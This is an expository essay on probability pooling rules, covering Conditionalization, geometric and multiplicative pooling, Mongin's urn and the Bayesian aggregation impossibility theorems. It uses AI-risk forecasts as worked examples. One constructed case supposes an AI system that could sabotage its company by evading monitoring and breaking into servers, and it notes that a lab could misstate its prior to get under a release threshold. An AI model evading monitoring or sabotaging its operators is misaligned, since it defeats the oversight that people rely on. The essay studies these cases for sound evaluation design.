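Russell and colleagues ask whether the board could adopt a different rule. A pooling rule satisfies Conditionalization if the group gets the same credences whether its members update before pooling or the group updates after pooling. It satisfies Irrelevant Alternatives, also called eventwise independence, if the group's credence in a claim depends only on the members' credences in that claim. It satisfies Non-Dictatorship if the group's credences don't always copy one member's. Their Fact 1 is that no rule satisfies all three if there are at least three possible outcomes.

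The proof starts with a claim to which every member gives a credence of zero. Learning that the claim is false changes nobody's credences, so the pooled credences stay the same. Conditionalization also requires the pooled credences after the news to equal the old ones updated on the claim being false, and the updated credences give the claim zero. The group must therefore give zero to any claim that all its members give zero.

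Carl Wagner proved that only weighted averages satisfy both eventwise independence and the condition that the group gives zero probability to any event that every member gives zero probability. The reasoning is the same as in the earlier proof for linear pooling, which used unanimity mainly to establish this condition.

The last step is to show that a weighted average satisfies Conditionalization only if one member has all the weight. Suppose a member with weight w above zero gives E a credence of 80% and is sure that X is true if E is, while everyone else gives E a credence of 20% and is sure that X is false if E is true. If they all learn E and then average, the group's credence in X is w. If they average first and the group then learns E, its credence in X is 0.8w / (0.8w + 0.2(1 − w)). When w is one half, the two results are 50% and 80%. They are equal only when w is 1, so any member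 with weight above zero must have all the weight, which makes her a dictator.

Writers on peer disagreement often assume that equally well-informed peers can compromise on one question at a time. Russell and colleagues point out that this is impossible for anyone who accepts Conditionalization, because the compromise on one question has to depend on what the peers think about other questions.

### When the group must overrule a shared credence

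The board could drop eventwise independence and keep some weaker conditions. Anonymity requires that the result doesn't depend on which member holds which credences. Neutrality requires that it doesn't depend on what the outcomes are, so if everyone swaps their credences in two outcomes, the group's credences swap too. Unanimity requires that if every member gives a claim the same credence, so does the group. This is stronger than the linear pooling theorem's condition, which applies only when the members agree about everything. No rule satisfies these three conditions together with Conditionalization (Fact 2).

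Suppose two engineers know that exactly one of three pumps is broken.

| | Pump 1 | Pump 2 | Pump 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First engineer | 1/7 | 4/7 | 2/7 |
| Second engineer | 4/7 | 1/7 | 2/7 |
| Group | 5/14 | 5/14 | 2/7 |

Swapping the two engineers and also swapping pumps 1 and 2 leaves the table of credences unchanged, so by Anonymity and Neutrality the group must give pumps 1 and 2 the same credence. Both engineers give pump 3 a credence of 2/7, so by Unanimity the group must too. Pumps 1 and 2 share the remaining 5/7 equally, so each gets 5/14.

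Now they test pump 1 and find that it works. The first engineer updates to 2/3 for pump 2 and 1/3 for pump 3, and the second updates to 1/3 and 2/3. Their credences are mirror images again, so the group must give each pump 1/2. But if the group updates its own earlier credences, which were in the ratio 5 to 4 for pumps 2 and 3, it gets 5/9 and 4/9. The two results differ, which violates conditionalization.

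The argument also works with more outcomes if the engineers agree about the extra ones. It works for larger groups too if they split into two equal blocs, as the Acme board does. Russell and colleagues state the result for groups of any size.

Neutrality is the easiest of the four conditions to doubt, since a group might have good reasons to treat some outcomes differently from others. But even without Neutrality, no rule for two people satisfies Conditionalization, Anonymity and Unanimity (Fact 3). When two people learn that one of two outcomes has happened, their new probabilities depend only on how likely each person thought one outcome was compared with the other. Conditionalization therefore makes the group's ratio between two outcomes depend only on the members' ratios between those two, and the proof relies on this.

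Suppose one person thinks outcome 2 is twice as likely as outcome 1 and the other thinks it is four times as likely. We can find the group's ratio by comparing two situations.

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation A, first person | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 |
| Situation A, second person | 1/6 | 4/6 | 1/6 |
| Situation B, first person | 1/8 | 4/8 | 3/8 |
| Situation B, second person | 1/4 | 2/4 | 1/4 |

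In both situations, the first person thinks outcome 3 is three times as likely as outcome 1, and the second thinks they are equally likely, so the group's ratio of outcome 3 to outcome 1 is the same in both. The two people's ratios of outcome 2 to outcome 1 are 2 and 4 in situation A, and 4 and 2 in situation B, so by Anonymity the group's ratio for these outcomes is also the same in both. The group therefore has the same credences in both situations. By Unanimity it gives outcome 1 a credence of 1/6, because everyone does in A, and outcome 2 a credence of 1/2, because everyone does in B. This makes the group's ratio of outcome 2 to outcome 1 equal to 3, the plain average of 2 and 4.

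The same reasoning applies to other pairs of outcomes, but the averaged ratios can be inconsistent with one another. Suppose one person's credences in outcomes 1, 2 and 3 are in the proportions 1 : 2 : 8 and the other's are 1 : 4 : 8. The group's ratio between outcomes 2 and 1 has to be 3, the average of 2 and 4. Its ratio between outcomes 3 and 2 also has to be 3, the average of 4 and 2. So the group must think outcome 3 is nine times as likely as outcome 1, even though both people think it is eight times as likely.

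### Geometric pooling and a fixed prior

If a group updates consistently and treats its members equally, it will sometimes have to reject a credence that all its members share. Geometric pooling is one method that meets both conditions. Applied to the Acme board, it gives √(4/9 × 1/9) = 2/9 for "only anvils succeed" and 2/9 for each of the other three outcomes. After rescaling, each outcome has a probability of 1/4. The opening bet then has a 1/2 chance of paying and is worth $18,500, so the board refuses to pay $20,000 for it and the stockbroker's plan fails at the start.

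The drawback is that the board refuses a bet every member wants to take, which violates the Pareto principle even though the members share the same values. However, they agreed on 5/9 for opposite reasons, since half expected to win because of anvils and half because of balloons.

Russell and colleagues also prove that the only rules that satisfy Conditionalization and Neutrality and change smoothly with the members' credences are weighted forms of geometric pooling. The probability ratio between outcomes 3 and 1 is always the ratio between 3 and 2 times the ratio between 2 and 1. The formula that turns members' ratios into the group's ratio must therefore give the same result whether ratios are multiplied before or after it is applied. The only smooth formulas that do so raise each member's ratio to a fixed power, which is that member's weight, and multiply the results. Dietrich's *A theory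 of Bayesian groups* (2019) adds the qualifications that the number of outcomes must be finite, at least one weight must be above zero, and there must be at least one outcome that nobody rules out.

Geometric pooling lets any member veto an outcome by giving it zero probability, so the group needs at least one outcome that nobody rules out. *Support for Geometric Pooling* (Baccelli and Stewart 2020) defends the veto for groups whose members started with the same credences and have learned only true things. Suppose Ann and Bob at first think three outcomes equally likely. Then Ann learns that the first is false and Bob learns that the second is false. Geometric pooling makes the group certain of the third, which is what they would conclude if they shared their evidence. A plain average gives the third outcome only 50%. But the veto is a serious defect when a zero reflects stubbornness instead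 of knowledge.

A group can also satisfy Conditionalization by choosing one set of credences at the start, called a fixed prior, and then updating it only on claims that every member is certain of. The prior could be one member's credences, a randomly chosen set, the average of everyone's initial credences, or the credences an ideally rational person would have without any evidence, if such credences exist. Neutrality would require the prior to give every outcome the same probability.

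If the Acme board uses the average of its members' initial credences as its fixed prior, it does better than it would with geometric pooling. It buys the opening bet, as every member wants. It refuses the hedge because its credence that balloons will fail is 4/9.

But the board then ignores almost everything its members think later. Suppose anvils have failed, and all the members talk to a balloon engineer and raise their credence in balloons to 90%. The board's credence stays at 5/9 unless its prior included this conversation among the possibilities. Only certainty can change the board's credence. In another version of the rule, which updates on anything that at least one member is certain of, a member can lower her credence in an outcome from 1% to one in a million without affecting the group, but if she lowers it to zero, the group's credence drops to zero too.

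### External Bayesianity

Like most evidence, the conversation with the balloon engineer makes some outcomes more likely without ruling any out. Statisticians describe such evidence by its likelihood, the probability of seeing it if a given outcome is true. To update, you multiply your probability for each outcome by the likelihood under that outcome, then rescale so the probabilities sum to 1. A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if it gives the same result whether everyone updates on such evidence before pooling or the group updates afterwards.

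Geometric pooling has this property when the weights add up to one, and Dietrich and List give a short proof. Suppose the evidence has likelihood L for some outcome. If the members update first, each member's probability for that outcome gets multiplied by L. Pooling raises these to the powers w₁ to wₙ and multiplies them, so the group's number gets multiplied by

L^w₁ × … × L^wₙ = L^(w₁ + … + wₙ) = L.

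Updating the pooled credence also multiplies it by L. The rescaling factors are the same for every outcome, so they make no difference.

The fixed prior rule satisfies Conditionalization but is not externally Bayesian, because it responds only to certainties. Linear pooling satisfies neither condition. Suppose one director thinks there is a 20% chance that a product is dangerous and another thinks there is a 2% chance. They then see a test result that is twice as likely if the product is dangerous as if it is safe.

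| | Update, then pool | Pool, then update |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pooling | 18.6% | 19.8% |
| Geometric pooling | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Elkin and Pettigrew explain why this might matter in court. Suppose the product injures someone, and the company is liable if its board's credence that the product was dangerous was above 19%. Under linear pooling, liability depends on an arbitrary choice about the order of the calculation. Dietrich and List worry that someone who controls the test result could manipulate the board's credence by choosing whether to reveal the result before or after the directors pool their credences.

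External Bayesianity is a sensible requirement only when everyone receives the same evidence. Dietrich gives the example of a rain forecast on the radio and a group that has credences only about the weather. If everyone hears the forecast, the weights must add up to 1, as in the calculation above. If only one member hears it, the group's number gets multiplied by L raised to her weight, which is the right update only if her weight is 1. The same applies to every member, so using private evidence properly requires giving each of them a weight of 1. Those weights can't also add up to 1, so no rule of this kind handles both public and private evidence when the evidence lies outside what the group has credences about.

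With geometric pooling, the result also still depends on the order in which you consult other people. Suppose you are 40% confident that a candidate will win an election, and you talk to a friend who says 60% and another who says 80%, geometrically averaging your opinion with theirs each time. You end up at 66.7% if you talk to the 60% friend first and 61.0% if you talk to the 80% friend first. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, show that only one standard rule makes the order irrelevant even when you adjust your other beliefs after each conversation. That rule, called "upco", multiplies the odds instead of averaging them. Here it gives 80% in either order, which would be too confident if your friends had read the same polls as you. The order doesn't matter for a committee that pools all its members' credences at once.

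### Should the better predictor get more weight?

A natural objection to external Bayesianity is that it doesn't allow a group to put more trust in members who expected the evidence. When evidence arrives, the group learns about the world and also learns which members expected that evidence, so it seems right to trust those members more afterwards.

Suppose one expert puts the chance of a serious AI incident this year at 40% and another puts it at 20%. The incident happens, and they now put the chance of an eventual catastrophe at 30% and 3%, respectively.

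| Weights after the incident | Linear pooling | Geometric pooling |
|---|---|---|
| One half each | 16.5% | 10.3% |
| Two thirds for the expert who gave the incident 40% | 21% | 15.1% |

If the group trusted both experts equally before the incident, and one had thought it twice as likely as the other did, it is reasonable to give that expert twice as much weight now. With linear pooling, the group also gets 21% if it averages before the incident and then updates. With geometric pooling, external Bayesianity requires 10.3%, as if the incident were no evidence about which expert is more reliable.

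Dietrich and List mention externally Bayesian rules that let the weights vary with the members' credences. These rules don't answer the objection, because the weights can't change when everyone updates on the same evidence, which is when the objector wants them to change.

The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* supports linear pooling when one of several experts or models is roughly right and nobody knows which. Each expert's weight is then the chance that this expert is the right one, and it should change with the evidence. On this view, the Acme board could average its members' beliefs, but it should not have gone back to equal weights after anvils failed, because the balloon optimists had predicted the failure better.

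With shifting weights, the board would be safe from the stockbroker and would accept the opening bet. But it would have to give up a condition that Russell and colleagues assume throughout, that the group's credences depend only on what the members think now. It would also have to know how likely each member had thought the evidence was, which nobody has recorded for most real evidence. A panel could record these probabilities in advance for questions like the cruxes in the 2023 study, which will have answers by 2030.

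The case for geometric pooling is stronger when the experts have different amounts of the same information. One reader of the essay simulated experts who watched the same stream of news but stopped at different times, without knowing who had stopped last. The experts with more extreme credences had usually seen more news, so the geometric mean of the odds, which gives extreme credences more influence, did better than the average of the probabilities.

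But an extreme credence isn't always the better informed one. In the essay's example, someone will toss a coin 20 times. An expert with no special information gives any particular sequence about one chance in a million. Another expert who gives one sequence 10% has a less extreme credence but claims to know more. Similarly, a skeptic might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million because of strong evidence that it won't happen, or just from a habit of treating unfamiliar disasters as negligible.

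### How many kinds of catastrophe

Geometric pooling violates eventwise independence, so its results depend on how people divide up the possibilities. In the 2023 study's figures, dividing "no catastrophe" in two raised the pooled chance of a catastrophe. Dividing the catastrophe instead lowers that chance.

Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% and another at 2%. Geometric pooling gives 6.7%. Now suppose the group distinguishes two kinds of catastrophe, such as people losing control of AI systems and people misusing them.

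| | First expert | Second expert | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 19% | 1% | 4.6% |
| Misuse | 1% | 1% | 1.1% |
| No catastrophe | 80% | 98% | 94.3% |

The pooled chance of a catastrophe is now 5.7%, although neither expert has changed their estimate of it. A government that accepts risks of up to 6% would have refused this one before the split but would accept it now.

The drop occurs because the experts disagree about how likely loss of control is relative to misuse. If both thought that loss of control was 19 times as likely, the split would make no difference. When they disagree, the geometric averages of the parts always add up to less than the geometric average of the whole. Splitting the catastrophe can therefore only lower the catastrophe's share, while splitting the safe futures can only raise it.

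A more extreme disagreement produces a much larger drop. Suppose the first expert gives loss of control 19.99% and misuse 0.01%, and the second gives them 0.01% and 1.99%. Their totals are still 20% and 2%, but the pooled chance of a catastrophe is now about 0.7%, lower than either expert's estimate, because they disagree about which catastrophe is more likely. Linear pooling gives 11% in every case.

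*Average probabilities, not log odds* has a similar example with three experts and three outcomes. Each expert gives a different outcome 50% and the other two 25%. The geometric mean of the odds gives outcome A 32.5% if someone asks only about A, and 33.3% if they ask about all three outcomes and rescale the results to sum to 100%. The essay argues that the experts' answers about B and C don't count as extra evidence about A, because asking for them can only raise the figure for A. Real evidence could also lower it, because if you knew in advance that some evidence would make you more confident, you should already be more confident.

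Russell and colleagues defend the finer division in the Acme case. If the board pools only its members' credences that exactly one factory succeeds, geometric pooling gives 5/9, and the board buys the opening bet. But this pooled number omits what the members think about each factory, which the board needs to evaluate the hedge. On this view, the outcomes should be at least as detailed as anything the group expects to learn or bet on later.

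That works for two factories, because there are only four outcomes. Nobody has a complete list of the ways AI could go well or badly, and someone who adds an entry can change the group's estimate. A panel that uses geometric pooling should at least agree on the list of outcomes before anyone reveals a probability, and check how much the result changes under other reasonable lists.

### Averaging and independent risks

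Averaging can make events look related when every member thinks they are unrelated, as it did with the safety law and the chip factory. The same can happen with two risks. Suppose two experts both think that an AI catastrophe and a severe pandemic are unrelated.

| | First expert | Second expert | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 20% | 2% | 11% |
| Pandemic | 10% | 1% | 5.5% |
| Both | 2% | 0.02% | 1.01% |

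If the group thought the risks were independent, its credence in both would be 11% × 5.5%, or about 0.6%, but averaging gives 1.01%. When two people have equal weights and each thinks that two events are independent, this gap is always one quarter of the product of their disagreements about the two events. Here it is ¼ × 18% × 9%, or 0.405%. Unequal weights above zero replace the quarter with a smaller fraction, so the gap disappears only if the two people agree about one of the events or one of them has all the weight.

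This can change decisions when a group has to accept more of one risk to reduce the other. Suppose an advanced AI system would speed up vaccine research, and the group is willing to use it if the chance of an AI catastrophe is below 15%. The group's averaged credence is 11%, so it is willing. Then a pandemic begins. If the group updates its averaged credences, the chance of an AI catastrophe rises to 1.01 / 5.5, or 18.4%, even though neither expert thinks the pandemic is related to the danger from AI. The group then refuses to use the system just when it needs vaccines.

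Elkin and Pettigrew hold that a group that wants to be rational must preserve independence. They cite an argument by Henry Kyburg and Michael Pittarelli that a group that doesn't will accept bets that together lose money for certain. For example, a ticket might pay $1 million if both disasters happen. A group that goes by its members' average probability for that, 1.01%, will pay up to $10,100 for the ticket. If it also accepts its members' shared view that the disasters are independent, it will sell the ticket for $6,050. But the group loses money only because it uses two different probabilities for the same event. If it always uses 1.01%, nobody can exploit it with bets all made at the same time.

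There is also reason to think a group need not preserve independence. Russell and colleagues cite an example by Carl Wagner. If a die is fair, landing on an even number is independent of landing on a multiple of three. Someone else might think the die is loaded but that these two events happen to be independent. It is hard to see why a group should preserve this coincidence when it combines their credences.

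Dietrich and List still think a group should preserve independence when it reflects what causes what. The two experts' judgment that AI and pandemic disasters are independent could meet this condition, if they have looked for ways one disaster might lead to the other and found none.

Even then, the higher figure can make sense. If the group thinks one of the experts has the right model of the world but doesn't know which, a pandemic is evidence for the expert who gave it a 10% chance over the one who gave it 1%. That expert is also more worried about AI, so the group should become more worried too, even if it doesn't believe that pandemics cause AI catastrophes. The experts have no reason to make this adjustment, because each already trusts their own model.

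Geometric pooling would keep the two risks independent here because there are only four outcomes, but it doesn't guarantee this when there are more. After the pandemic begins, it would leave the chance of an AI catastrophe at 6.7%. The more worried expert forecast the pandemic better, so whether the group should use the AI system for vaccine research then depends on whether that is a good reason to trust the same expert about AI. Forecasting disease may have little in common with forecasting what AI systems will do.

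## Two observers with private evidence who agree and are both wrong

A group can also be right to reject a judgment that all its members share when each member has evidence the others lack. Mongin showed this with an urn that holds many black balls and a few white ones.

### The urn

Suppose one ball in ten is white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Each then tells an observer how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even, which means none or two. Neither hears the other's answer, and the observer sees neither ball.

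Suppose both draw white. The first person knows the total is even only if the second also drew white, so she says 10%. The second reasons the same way and says 10% too. But the observer knows that anyone who drew black would have said 90%. He concludes that both balls are white, so the total is certainly even.

| Balls drawn | How often | Credences in an even total | Average | Observer's credence |
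|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both white | 1% | 10% and 10% | 10% | 100% |
| One of each | 18% | 10% and 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Both black | 81% | 90% and 90% | 90% | 100% |

Neither person reasoned badly, since 10% is the right credence in an even total for someone who has seen only one white ball. Two white balls come up only once in a hundred rounds, but whenever both people call an even total unlikely, the total is even.

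Mongin used the case against the probabilistic unanimity principle, which says that if every member thinks one event is more likely than another, the group must think so too. Linear pooling always satisfies this principle, and in Savage's framework any group that satisfies it must have credences that are a weighted average of its members'. The urn example is therefore also evidence against linear pooling. Geometric pooling of the two answers does no better here, because it also gives 10%. A group that maximizes expected utility and respects unanimous preferences must satisfy the probabilistic principle, so the example counts against the Pareto principle too.

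According to Mongin, trouble is likely whenever the members have updated on different private information, the group can see their credences but not the information, and the members haven't told each other their credences.

### What changes when they share their answers

If the two people hear each other's answers, each can reason as the observer did. Both raise their credence to 100%, and hearing the new answers changes nothing. The group can now safely accept what its members agree on.

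More complicated cases might need several rounds of announcements, each causing another revision. Mongin conjectured that for any fixed number of rounds, someone could construct a case in which the unanimity principle still fails. The process has to end in agreement, because Aumann's agreement theorem of 1976 shows that two people who started with the same prior have equal credences once those credences are common knowledge (each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on).

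People can reach equal credences without using all their combined evidence, though. Suppose half the balls in the urn are white and two people each draw one. Whatever color each person draws, her credence that they drew an even number of white balls between them is 50%, so stating it reveals nothing about her ball. They will agree on 50% however long they discuss their credences, but they would know the answer immediately if they showed each other the balls.

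### Multiplicative pooling

Dietrich and List propose a condition for groups whose members have private evidence. Individualwise Bayesianity requires the group to reach the same probabilities whether one member updates on some evidence before pooling or the whole group updates on it afterwards. They prove that only multiplicative pooling satisfies it:

P(ω) = c × P₀(ω) × P₁(ω) × … × Pₙ(ω).

P₀ is a fixed set of probabilities, and c makes the total equal one, as in geometric pooling.

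This rule works because when one member updates, her probability for each outcome is multiplied by the likelihood of the evidence, and so is the product. To see why no other rule works, suppose the members of a group each give all outcomes equal probability, and call the group's result P₀. A member can move from equal credences to any nonzero credences by updating on evidence whose likelihoods are proportional to the new credences. So we can change the members' credences one person at a time, and each change must multiply the group's probabilities by that member's new credences.

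The choice of P₀ depends on what the members believed before they got their private evidence. If they shared a prior p and nobody has learned anything since, the group should also have p. That is only possible if P₀ is proportional to 1/pⁿ⁻¹, which stops the rule from counting the prior once for every member. For two people and a yes-or-no question, this gives

group's odds = first person's odds × second person's odds ÷ prior odds.

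*Bayesian Group Belief* (Dietrich 2008) derives this formula from Bayes' rule. The calculation doesn't require the evidence itself, so people only have to report their priors and current credences. This is useful when the evidence is hard to describe, such as a juror's impression of a defendant's smile.

In Dietrich's example, two jurors are each 75% sure that a defendant is guilty. If their shared prior was 50%, the group should be 90% sure. If it was 75%, their evidence has not changed their view and the group should stay at 75%. If it was 90%, both have seen evidence of innocence and the group should be only 50% sure. Elkin and Pettigrew note that, among multiplicative rules, only the geometric ones always preserve probabilities on which the members agree. Preserving the jurors' 75% would ignore some of their evidence unless their prior was also 75%.

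The formula also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent given each possible answer. The draws from the urn are not, because an even total requires both balls to be the same color. The prior chance of an even total is 82%, so the formula turns two credences of 10% into 0.3%, which is even further from the truth than their average.

### What the rule does to 20% and 0.12%

In the 2023 study, one side put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% and the other at 0.12%. If two people with those estimates started from the same prior and have independent private evidence, the group's credence depends heavily on that prior.

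| Shared prior | Effect of the first person's evidence on the odds | Effect of the second person's evidence | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | multiplied by 250 | multiplied by 1.2 | 23% |
| 1% | multiplied by 25 | divided by 8.4 | 2.9% |
| 50% | divided by 4 | divided by 832 | 0.03% |

A credence of 20% reflects alarming evidence if the person started at 1%, and reassuring evidence if they started at 50%. If two people both started at 50% and are now at 20%, combining their evidence makes the group less worried than either of them.

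If the members' current credences stay fixed, a higher prior makes the group less worried about a catastrophe. Dietrich explains that the higher prior means the evidence for a catastrophe was weaker. The group counts the prior once but counts every member's evidence, so the weaker evidence lowers the group's credence by more than the higher prior raises it.

There is no accepted prior for an AI catastrophe, and the two people may never have shared one. Harsanyi held that rational people's beliefs differ only because their information does, but Dietrich thinks people can interpret the same information differently. When their priors differ, his formula multiplies a prior chosen for the group by the ratio of each member's current credence to her own prior. He defends choosing the group's prior by geometric pooling, since the members' priors rest only on information they all have. With that choice,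 if the two people started at 20% and 0.12% and have no private evidence, the group's credence is 1.7%, the same as under ordinary geometric pooling.

The 2023 study looks more like this last case. After eight weeks of exchanging arguments, the participants probably had little private evidence left but still disagreed. Multiplying their odds would then count the same evidence many times.

### Treating opinions as evidence

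The observer at the urn treated the two answers as evidence and updated on them, rather than averaging or multiplying them. Statisticians call this the supra-Bayesian approach. To use it, a group needs a prior probability for each outcome and the probability of each combination of answers given each outcome. It then updates on the answers it hears.

This approach can adjust for an expert who exaggerates, or for two experts who used the same data. Bradley's *Learning from Others* compares two scientists who ran separate experiments with two who ran one experiment together. If both report that a hypothesis is very probable, the separate experiments should persuade us more. A linear average with fixed weights gives the same result in both cases.

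But nobody has all these probabilities. Someone who knows little about wine can hardly say how likely a wine expert is to praise a particular bottle. Bradley remarks that supra-Bayesians have to be "cognitive super-Humans". Dietrich adds that agreeing on the probabilities might be a harder pooling problem than the original one.

A simple rule that gave the same results as the supra-Bayesian method would therefore be valuable, but linear pooling isn't one. Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera (1995), in *Coherent combination of experts' opinions*, define an expert as someone who shares your view of the world but knows more, so that you would adopt her opinion if you heard it. When the experts start from a common prior, linear pooling with positive weights matches the supra-Bayesian result only if they are all certain to report the same credence.

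Evidence moves credences away from the prior, and more evidence moves them further on average. Someone who hears every expert knows at least as much as each of them, so her credence must vary at least as much as each expert's, and more unless the two are always equal. But a weighted average of the experts' credences can't vary more than theirs do on average. So her credence can be a weighted average of theirs only if every expert always has the same credence as she does. In the urn example, the observer always ends at 0% or 100%, while the average is always 10%, 50% or 90%.

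Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues object in *Updating on the Credences of Others* (2016) that linear averaging also rules out what they call synergy, in which people's credences support one another.

Bradley also argued that linear averaging conflicts with Bayesian updating, but Dawid and Mortera (2020), in *Resolving some contradictions in the theory of linear opinion pools*, found a mathematical error that invalidates his main result. Baccelli and Stewart point out that the conclusion about positive weights still holds, because the 1995 paper had already proved it.

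Linear pooling still fails when people report more detail. Suppose each person at the urn reported a credence in all four possible pairs of draws. If both had drawn white, each would give "both white" 10%, and any weighted average of their credences would also be 10%. Geometric pooling would give it 100%, because each person gives 0% to the pairs that contradict their own draw, and any pair that either person gives 0% stays at 0% in the pool. That rules out the other three pairs.

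Baccelli and Stewart prove that geometric pooling is the only rule that always matches the supra-Bayesian result when people share a prior, reveal all their credences and learn only facts that rule outcomes out. These are strong assumptions. In particular, the result of a safety test usually makes a danger more or less likely without ruling it out. Listing every possible test result among the outcomes would solve this in principle, but the list could become enormous.

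### A laboratory and an evaluator with separate results

Private evidence matters for AI safety when a laboratory and an outside evaluator don't share their test results. In a constructed example, both want to know whether a new AI system could sabotage the company that runs it. Each starts with a credence of 1% and raises it to 10% after testing. They have agreed to release the system if the chance is below 20%. Any kind of averaging gives 10%, so they release it.

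What they should believe depends on how their results are related:

| Evidence | Chance that the system is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Both watched the same test | 10% |
| Each ran a separate, independent test | 55% |
| Each found one of two weaknesses that are dangerous only together | 100% |

In the second row, each test multiplied the odds by 11, so together they multiplied them by 121. In the third row, the system is dangerous only if it can both evade monitoring and break into the company's servers. The two abilities were independent, and each had a 10% chance beforehand. The laboratory discovered that the system can evade monitoring, and the evaluator discovered that it can break into the servers. Like the two people with white balls, each thinks the ability it didn't discover is unlikely. Multiplicative pooling would give 55% here too, which is too low but high enough to stop the release.

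If they can't share the results, they should share exact credences, not just verdicts. If the evaluator says only that the risk is "below 20%", the laboratory learns nothing, because the evaluator would have said the same if it had found that the servers were secure and the risk was zero. If it says "10%", a laboratory that knows about the two possible weaknesses can work out what the evaluator found.

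Sharing credences gives observers a new way to manipulate the group. They can overstate their priors, which makes the same current credences look more reassuring. Suppose the laboratory in the second row wants to release the system and falsely claims that its prior was 20%. Its own test then seems to have lowered its credence. If the group pools the two priors geometrically, as Dietrich suggests, its credence falls from 55% to 19.7%, just under the limit. The laboratory and the evaluator should therefore record their priors before testing begins.

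## Two directors who vote to launch an AI system for opposite reasons

The laboratory and the evaluator agreed to release their system because neither knew what the other had found. Two people can also agree on a bad choice after sharing everything they know, if they disagree about both what is likely and what is good.

### The bridge and the duel

Mongin imagined a poor, traditional country considering a bridge to a richer, fast-growing neighbor. An international organization will pay for the bridge if the people agree. Some of them want it because they expect an influx of foreign goods, people and techniques to end a way of life they consider backward. The others love that way of life and think their country is too small to interest foreign businesses, so they expect the bridge only to make life a little more convenient for the poor. Mongin argued that their unanimous support gives the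 organization no case for building it.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, tell a similar story about two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel, although either could back down. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting, and −5 to losing, which means death. Fighting makes sense only for a man who thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6, or about 83%, and each man puts his own chance at 85% or more. At 85%, the expected utility of fighting is 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.10.

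Both men prefer to fight, so a society that follows the Pareto principle must prefer the duel too. But their utilities add up to −4 whoever wins, and they would not fight if they agreed about who was likely to win.

### The launch vote

The launch vote is a hypothetical case of the same kind. Two directors of a company must decide whether to launch an AI system, which will either transform society or turn out to be a modest tool. Both assign a utility of 0 to not launching.

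| | Director 1 | Director 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that the system will transform society | 90% | 10% |
| Utility of a transformed society | 5 | −10 |
| Utility of a modest tool | −3 | 2 |
| Expected utility of launching | 4.2 | 0.8 |

Both directors vote to launch. Director 1 hopes for a transformed society, which she thinks is 90% likely, and would see a modest tool as a waste of the company's money. Her expected utility from launching is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−3) = 4.2. Director 2 dreads a transformed society but thinks it only 10% likely, and he would be glad to sell a useful tool. His expected utility is 0.1 × (−10) + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8.

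Suppose the company adds up the directors' utilities with equal weight. A transformed society totals 5 − 10 = −5 and a modest tool totals −3 + 2 = −1. Both are worse than not launching, so the company should not launch, whatever credence it adopts. Linear and geometric pooling both give 50% here, which makes the total expected utility −3.

Both directors vote to launch only because they disagree about what will happen. Director 1 favors launching if her credence in transformation is above 37.5%, and Director 2 favors it if his is below about 16.7%. No single credence meets both conditions, so if they discussed the forecast until they agreed, at least one of them would change their vote. If they settled on 25%, both would vote against launching.

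Both directors can be rational. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) gives hypothetical wars and financial crises in 2060 as examples of one-off events that may not have objective probabilities. The effect of a new kind of AI system may not have one either.

A chair who sees only two votes in favor can't tell this case from one in which the directors agree about everything. The chair could check by asking each director how they would vote if the other's forecast were right. Director 1's expected utility falls to −2.2 with Director 2's credence of 10%, and Director 2's falls to −8.8 with Director 1's credence of 90%.

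### How much each director counts

Adding the utilities assumes that one point on Director 1's scale matters as much as one point on Director 2's. As with Ruth and Daniel, the directors' choices can't establish this, so the company needs some other basis for the comparison, such as how each outcome would affect people's lives.

Suppose Director 1's utilities have a weight of w and Director 2's have a weight of 1 − w. The totals are then

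transformed society: 5w − 10(1 − w) = 15w − 10

modest tool: −3w + 2(1 − w) = 2 − 5w.

The total for a transformed society is negative if w is below 2/3, and the total for a modest tool is negative if w is above 0.4. If w is between 0.4 and 2/3, launching is therefore worse than not launching in both outcomes. With equal weights, the company could shrink Director 1's numbers by almost a third, or nearly double them, and still reach the same conclusion, so a fairly large mistake about the scales would not change it.

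Outside that range, the company's credence matters again.

| Weight on Director 1 | Transformed society | Modest tool | Launch if the credence in transformation is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −5.5 | 0.5 | below 8.3% |
| 0.5 | −5 | −1 | never |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | −1.5 | above 75% |

If the company also uses these weights to average the directors' credences, it launches only when Director 1's weight is above about 72% or below about 7%. At weights in between, it doesn't launch, even though both directors want to.

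Suppose instead that each director stood to gain 5 from the outcome they expected and lose 3 from the other. Their reasons would be just as opposed as before, but the equally weighted total would be 2 in both outcomes, so the company should launch whatever its credence. Spurious unanimity is therefore a reason to recalculate the total, and the answer may still be to launch.

### What the theorems prove

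The launch vote uses convenient numbers, but the conflict it shows is general. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, studied procedures in which the group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs, and its values only on the members' values. The group must adopt any belief that all its members share, and it must never choose an option when every member prefers the same alternative. They proved that a procedure can meet these conditions only if it takes the group's beliefs from a single member.

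In the launch vote, the company pooled the directors' credences and utilities separately, averaging the credences and adding the utilities before multiplying the results. One might hope to do better by letting the directors' values affect how much their forecasts count.

That doesn't help, at least for two people. In 1989, Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish placed no restriction on how a group forms its preferences, requiring only that they follow expected utility and respect every preference the two people share. They showed that if the two people differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, the group's preferences must be identical to those of one of them.

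Mongin's *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995) extended this to groups of any size in Savage's framework. Mongin also considered one fixed set of members at a time, so a company can't avoid the result by designing a formula for its own directors. Only dictatorships are possible under the weak Pareto principle, and no rule is possible under the strong one.

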